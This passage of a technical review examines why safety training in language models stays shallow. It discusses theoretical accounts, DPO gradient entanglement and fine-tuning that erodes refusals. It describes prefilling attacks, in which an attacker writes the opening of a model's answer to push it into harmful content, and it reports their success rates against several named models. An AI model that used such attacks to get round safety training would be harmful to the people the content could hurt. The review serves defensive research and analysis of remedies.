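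The ranking by He and colleagues, which used both harmful and safe references, separated Alpaca examples more sharply, from 3.8 to 66.5 per cent, partly because it compared the 100 most extreme examples at each end, while Bach and colleagues compared whole fifths of a dataset. The ranking was less reliable on Dolly, and both results come from a single older model. Similarity between datasets is the weakest of the three, because its effect was small and changed direction between studies.

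No one has properly tested whether gradient conflict in the strict sense, a negative inner product with the gradient of a safety loss, predicts safety erosion. A proper test would rank harmless examples only by the inner product of their gradients with refusal gradients, then train separate models on the most conflicting, least conflicting and random examples. It would match the three sets for answer length and gradient size, and use LoRA or a moderate learning rate so that training on random examples does not itself destroy safety.

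The training method made more difference in Guo and colleagues' experiments than any of these rankings did. A dataset that is harmless under LoRA could severely damage safety under full fine-tuning, and a forecast based only on the data could wrongly class it as safe. The forecast would also need to account for the length of training, since LoRA kept the original Llama model's harmful-response rate at 2.4 per cent after 100 examples but not after 5,000.

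## Why safety training can stay shallow without conflict

In 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of a model's answer. Later in the answer, the model's predictions stay close to what they were before the training. An attacker who can prefill the answer, meaning write its opening for the model, can therefore often get the model to continue with harmful content. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still described deep alignment as an open challenge.

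The cosine similarity between safety and capability gradients would not detect this weakness. Researchers have proposed explanations based on how the safety gradient varies over the course of an answer, or how two parts of a safety loss interact, and none of these explanations involves the capability gradient.

### Young's proof

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, uses a harm function that scores every complete answer between 0 and 1. Training lowers the average score of the model's own answers, with the usual RLHF KL penalty. The expected harm h_t is the average final score when the model finishes an answer from its first t tokens.

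The proof relates expected harm to the score function, which despite its name has nothing to do with the harm score. It is the gradient of the log-probability of the next token,

∇ log P(y_t | y_<t),

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for all the tokens before it. This vector is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. Its average over all the tokens the model might write is zero, because raising the probability of some tokens lowers that of others.

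Young proves that the gradient of average harm is a sum with one term for each position, and that the term for position t is

E[Cov(h_t, ∇ log P(y_t | y_<t))].

The covariance measures how much expected harm and the score function vary together across the possible next tokens, and E averages over the openings the model writes. If every next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing.

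In a simple example, a model writes a three-token answer. The first token is "Sure" or "Sorry", each with probability 0.5. After "Sorry", the answer is harmless. After "Sure", the second token leads to real instructions (harm 1) with probability 0.8 or to a vague remark (harm 0) with probability 0.2. The third token is a full stop or an exclamation mark, with equal probability. Each choice has one parameter, the log-odds of its first option.

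| Choice | Expected harm after each option | Score function for each option | Chance of facing the choice | Contribution to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" or "Sorry" | 0.8 or 0 | 0.5 or −0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Instructions or vague remark | 1 or 0 | 0.2 or −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Full stop or exclamation mark | No difference | 0.5 or −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

For the opening word, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 × (−0.5) = 0.20. Training therefore acts most strongly on the opening word, less on the second token, and not at all on the punctuation. The second token is the last position that can affect harm, which Young calls the harm horizon.

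The imbalance grows as training succeeds. Once the probability of "Sure" has fallen to 0.01, the contributions are 0.0079 for the opening word and 0.0016 for the second token, because the model rarely opens with "Sure" and so rarely reaches the second choice. The model then learns almost nothing more about how to behave after "Sure", which is where prefilling puts it.

Young proves a weaker result for answers that become harmful gradually. The squared length of a position's contribution is at most proportional to its harm information, which is the average variance in expected harm that the token introduces. In the example, the harm information values are 0.16, 0.08 and 0, which add up to the total variance of harm, 0.24. If the penalty on harm is weak enough, the KL divergence from the starting model at each position has an upper limit that is also proportional to harm information, which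 would explain the pattern that Qi and colleagues observed.

### What the proof assumes

The zero-gradient result requires that no later token can change the harm score. But a model that gives one dangerous step and then stops has done less harm than one that finishes. If the harm function reflected this, later tokens would receive a weak signal. Suppose the model stops early with probability 0.001 and stopping lowers harm from 1 to 0.5. The covariance is then about 0.0005, a four-hundredth of the signal for the opening word in the example. Later tokens would then train very slowly, rather than not at all as in Young's theorem.

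The theorem also concerns answers that the model samples itself. Young applies the conclusion to DPO, which has the same ideal solution as RLHF but a different gradient, because it learns from fixed pairs of answers. SFT trains the model to predict every token of a written refusal, whether or not that token affects harm.

The simplest form of the result on KL divergence assumes that each position has its own parameters, whereas a real model uses the same weights at every position. Young allows for shared weights in an appendix and finds that training can then change late tokens too, but that these changes have zero covariance with expected harm. This follows from the definition of the horizon, since nothing can vary with harm once harm is settled. The result doesn't establish whether learning to begin with "Sorry" also makes the model more likely to write "Sorry" after a harmful opening.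 Young predicts that it does not, and suggests testing this by measuring both the KL divergence and the probability of a refusal at late positions, but the paper contains no experiments.

Young proposes a recovery penalty as a remedy. Training also includes harmful openings of various lengths, and penalizes the model when it is unlikely to continue with a recovery token such as "Sorry". Beyond the harm horizon, the best solution adds a fixed amount β to the log-odds of recovery. If the starting model would recover with probability 0.01, a β of 4.6 raises this to one half. If the probability is one in a million, as it might be deep inside a harmful answer, reaching one half takes a β of 13.8. Larger values also move the model further from its starting point, so Young expects it to lose some fluency or knowledge as safety deepens.

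### Gradients that weaken along the answer

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute shallow safety training to the way language models train on sequences, whatever the safety method. They argue that the gradient weakens at later positions because later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilute the signal, and because the computations for early tokens also affect every later prediction. The dilution argument is doubtful, because the gradient of the loss at every position passes back through the same number of layers. The paper defines the gradient's size at each position but reports no measurements of it.

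The evidence comes from comparing the predictions of an aligned Llama model with those of its base version. The KL divergence between them falls from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later on. After harmful prompts with a prefilled opening, the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does to about 45 tokens at early positions and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 for ordinary instructions.

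These counts are weak evidence of incomplete training. Successful safety training would create base-favoured tokens too, because it lowers the probability of harmful words. The counts also fall as the answer goes on, although under the theory training should fail most at the end. Bach and colleagues attribute the high early counts to contention between the two models and the later ones to a lack of gradient, an explanation that could fit almost any pattern. Their comparison pairs a Llama-3.1 base model with an aligned Llama-3 model, so some differences may come from the version change.

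Penalizing tokens that the base model favours while the model writes its answer cut the success rate of four-token prefilling attacks from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent, and lowered the score on MMLU's exam questions by only 1.2 points. The penalty was then built into training and tested against longer prefills.

| Model | Prefilling success before | Prefilling success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
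| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0 | 0.5 | 45.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1 | 14.8 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1 | 16.4 | 73.0 | 72.7 |

The method made prefilling much less effective with almost no loss of exam accuracy, so a model doesn't seem to need shallow safety training to be capable. But the method also imitates a teacher that exaggerates the differences between the aligned and base models, and it trains on 330 harmful prompts with answers, so its success doesn't show that weakening gradients caused the problem. The earlier remedy of training on refusals that follow a harmful opening had nearly the same result on Llama-2, where it lowered prefilling success to 0.8 per cent.

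### Refusals that finish themselves

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation for why the later words of a refusal produce weak gradients. A language model tends to continue a text the way it began, a property they call autoregressive consistency. Given the words "I cannot help with", even a model without safety training will probably complete the refusal. Since it already predicts the later words well, training on them produces little gradient.

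They prove this for SFT and DPO. If the model gives each late token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its log-probability has a length below

C√(2ε) / (1 − ε),

where C limits how strongly the model's output scores respond to its parameters. With ε at 0.0001, the bound is 0.014C. Given a small enough learning rate and some smoothness conditions, late gradients stay small throughout a fixed number of steps.

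Real models are far less certain than the theorem assumes. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off, but the researchers describe values of around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text. With ε at 0.5, the bound is 2C, which is useless because the gradient can never exceed √2 C. Late tokens also outnumber early ones, so their combined gradient could be large even if each contributes less. The measurements still support the general idea, as the researchers say.

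Their experiments test the theory's prediction that, if models simply continue what they have begun, a harmful passage should redirect them anywhere in an answer, even after a long refusal. The researchers retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary refusals, on refusals that follow a harmful opening, or on refusals that follow a harmful passage inserted partway through a refusal. For the last, the training procedure tried 32 positions and used the one where the model was most likely to continue harmfully. The table gives harmful-response rates for test passages of 25 and 100 tokens, averaged over three runs.

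| Refusals used in training | Inserted passage, 25 tokens | Inserted passage, 100 tokens | Harmful opening, 25 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.6 | 85.8 | 75.3 | 84.3 |
| After a harmful opening | 18.4 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 20.9 |
| After an inserted passage | 2.7 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 21.2 |

More training on ordinary refusals left the model easy to redirect, both at the start of an answer and in the middle of a refusal. Training on harmful openings helped in both places, but much less in the middle. A safe beginning therefore does not protect the rest of the answer. The insertion method also worked on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, although on Gemma it protected somewhat less against harmful openings than training on such openings did.

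The scoring was crude because it counted an answer as harmful if its next 50 tokens contained no word or phrase from a list of standard refusals, so a harmless change of subject would count as a failure. The differences between training methods are still too large to dismiss. They show that models learn to recover when the training data include situations where they need to. But Lyu and colleagues did not measure gradients by position, so the experiments don't test their explanation of why ordinary training fails.

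### Telling the explanations apart

Young, Bach and colleagues, and Lyu and colleagues all conclude that the later part of an answer receives little safety gradient. As a remedy, they all train the model on answers that have already started to go wrong, but they disagree about why late tokens are hard to train. Young argues that these tokens can no longer affect harm. Lyu and colleagues say the model already predicts them, and Bach and colleagues attribute the difficulty to their late position.

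Researchers could test the three theories against each other on any open model by measuring the gradient for an unexpected but harmless word near the end of a refusal. Under SFT, Lyu's theory predicts a large gradient because the model assigned the word a low probability, while Bach's predicts a small one. Under RLHF, Young's theory predicts no gradient because the word does not affect harm.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It trains a model to assess each request and write a safety decision before replying. The KL divergence between the aligned and unaligned models then extends across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards, instead of being concentrated in the first few tokens. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, so the decision controls what follows.

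This result fits Young's theory well, because the largest change has moved to the point where the model's output determines whether the reply will be harmful. It also fits Lyu's, since the reply is easier to predict after that point. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that the signal weakens simply because a token comes late.

### When preferred and rejected answers move together

Training on preference pairs can also fail in a way that affects whole answers rather than their later tokens. DPO widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, but its loss doesn't require the preferred answer to become more likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, attribute the resulting failures to what they call gradient entanglement.

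Let g_w be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability and g_l that of the rejected answer's. A DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l. To first order, the log-probabilities change as follows:

preferred: C(‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

rejected: C(g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

Here C is a positive number that depends on the learning rate and on how well the model already separates the two answers. The preferred answer becomes less likely if the inner product exceeds ‖g_w‖², and the rejected answer becomes more likely if the inner product exceeds ‖g_l‖². The two cannot happen in the same step, because the inner product is at most ‖g_w‖‖g_l‖.

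Suppose g_w is (2, 1), g_l is (4, 1) and C is 0.1. The inner product is 9, and the squared lengths are 5 and 17. After one step, the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 0.4 and the rejected answer's by 0.8. The gap widens by 0.4, so the DPO loss falls even though the model is now less likely to give the preferred answer. The lost probability goes to answers outside the training pair.

The cosine between g_w and g_l is 0.98 here, so the failure comes from strong agreement between the two gradients. In a sense, there is still a conflict within the safety objective, because raising one answer's probability and lowering the other's require nearly opposite changes to the parameters. Comparing the total safety gradient with a capability gradient would not reveal this conflict, because the total contains only the difference g_w − g_l.

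Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarize online posts, using nine preference methods, and measured cosines of about 0.80 to 0.90 between the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers. At a cosine of 0.85, the preferred answer becomes less likely whenever the rejected answer's gradient is more than 18 per cent longer than the preferred answer's. In one pair of runs, the log-probabilities of both answers fell in Llama and rose in Mistral. A rise in the rejected answer's probability would be worrying in safety training, where that answer may be harmful. The preferred answer's probability kept rising under methods that reward it separately, as the formulas predict.

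A smaller experiment with GPT-2 traces the agreement to the words that both answers share. The model learned to label the sentiment of short messages from pairs of answers that differed in a single word. When the answers consisted only of "Positive" and "Negative", their gradients soon had a negative cosine and the preferred answer became more likely. When both answers continued with the same words, the cosine was positive and the preferred answer became less likely. Longer shared endings increased the cosine and made the preferred answer's probability fall further. The gradients for the contrasting words opposed each other, while those for identical words were closely aligned.

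In this experiment, the cosine put the three sets of answers in the right order, but the exact condition did not correctly predict whether the preferred answers would gain or lose probability. The preferred answers with shared endings lost probability even though the inner product stayed below the threshold. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the first-order approximation was too loose.

### From similar answers to lost refusals

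Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that this kind of failure can make a model much less safe. When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. In a simpler case, they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, while the probability of "Yes" rose.

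To find the pairs responsible, they derived a score from the model's internal representations. For each answer, they add up the representations at every token, giving a vector H_w for the preferred answer and H_l for the rejected one. The score is

H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

The similarity score has the same form as Yuan's condition for the preferred answer to become less likely, but it uses representations instead of gradients. Pairs with high scores contributed most to the drop in the preferred answer's probability, and other similarity measures did not identify these pairs. Removing high-scoring pairs from the safety data prevented the fall in refusals more effectively than adding an SFT loss on the preferred answers.

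*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient inner products to set how strongly DPO penalizes each token in a rejected answer. Before training, the method compares each rejected token's gradient with the gradient of the preferred answer in the same pair and with the average gradient over all preferred answers. DPO then penalizes the token less if its gradient agrees with either. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the method scored on average 0.97 points higher than standard DPO across 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering.

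The method weights every rejected token between about 0.27 and 0.73, where ordinary DPO uses 1. Some of the gain over DPO could therefore come from penalizing rejected answers less overall. The benchmarks measure capability, so they don't show whether the method would preserve refusals.

### Measurements that could reveal shallow training

Gradient size at each token position is the natural measurement for the theories of Young, Bach and Lyu, but its meaning depends on the text. A small gradient late in a refusal may show only that the model can already finish refusals. A refusal that begins after a harmful opening is more informative. A model with shallow safety training assigns that refusal a very low probability, so its loss there is high and its gradient would usually be large, but ordinary safety data never include such refusals. A developer would have to compare the gradient that the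 training data supply at each position with the gradient needed to teach the model to recover from a harmful opening.

Nobody has tested whether such a comparison can predict which models will be easy to redirect. Young and Lyu and colleagues derive limits on the gradient at each position, and Bach and colleagues define its size, but none of them reports measured values or makes such predictions. To test this, researchers could compute the gradients for several safety datasets before training, train a model on each dataset, and then try harmful openings of different lengths on each model.

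For preference training, the useful measurements are the inner product of the two gradients in each pair and the length of each gradient. The filtering experiment by Razin and colleagues comes closest to a forecasting test, since their score identified in advance the pairs that would reduce refusals, and removing those pairs preserved refusals. But they computed the score from representations rather than gradients, and it predicted an immediate loss of refusals rather than shallow compliance.

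As with the alignment tax, any of these forecasts would have to be worth using instead of a short trial run. In this case, the developer would do the run and then measure how likely the model is to return to a refusal after a harmful opening of 5, 20 or 100 tokens.
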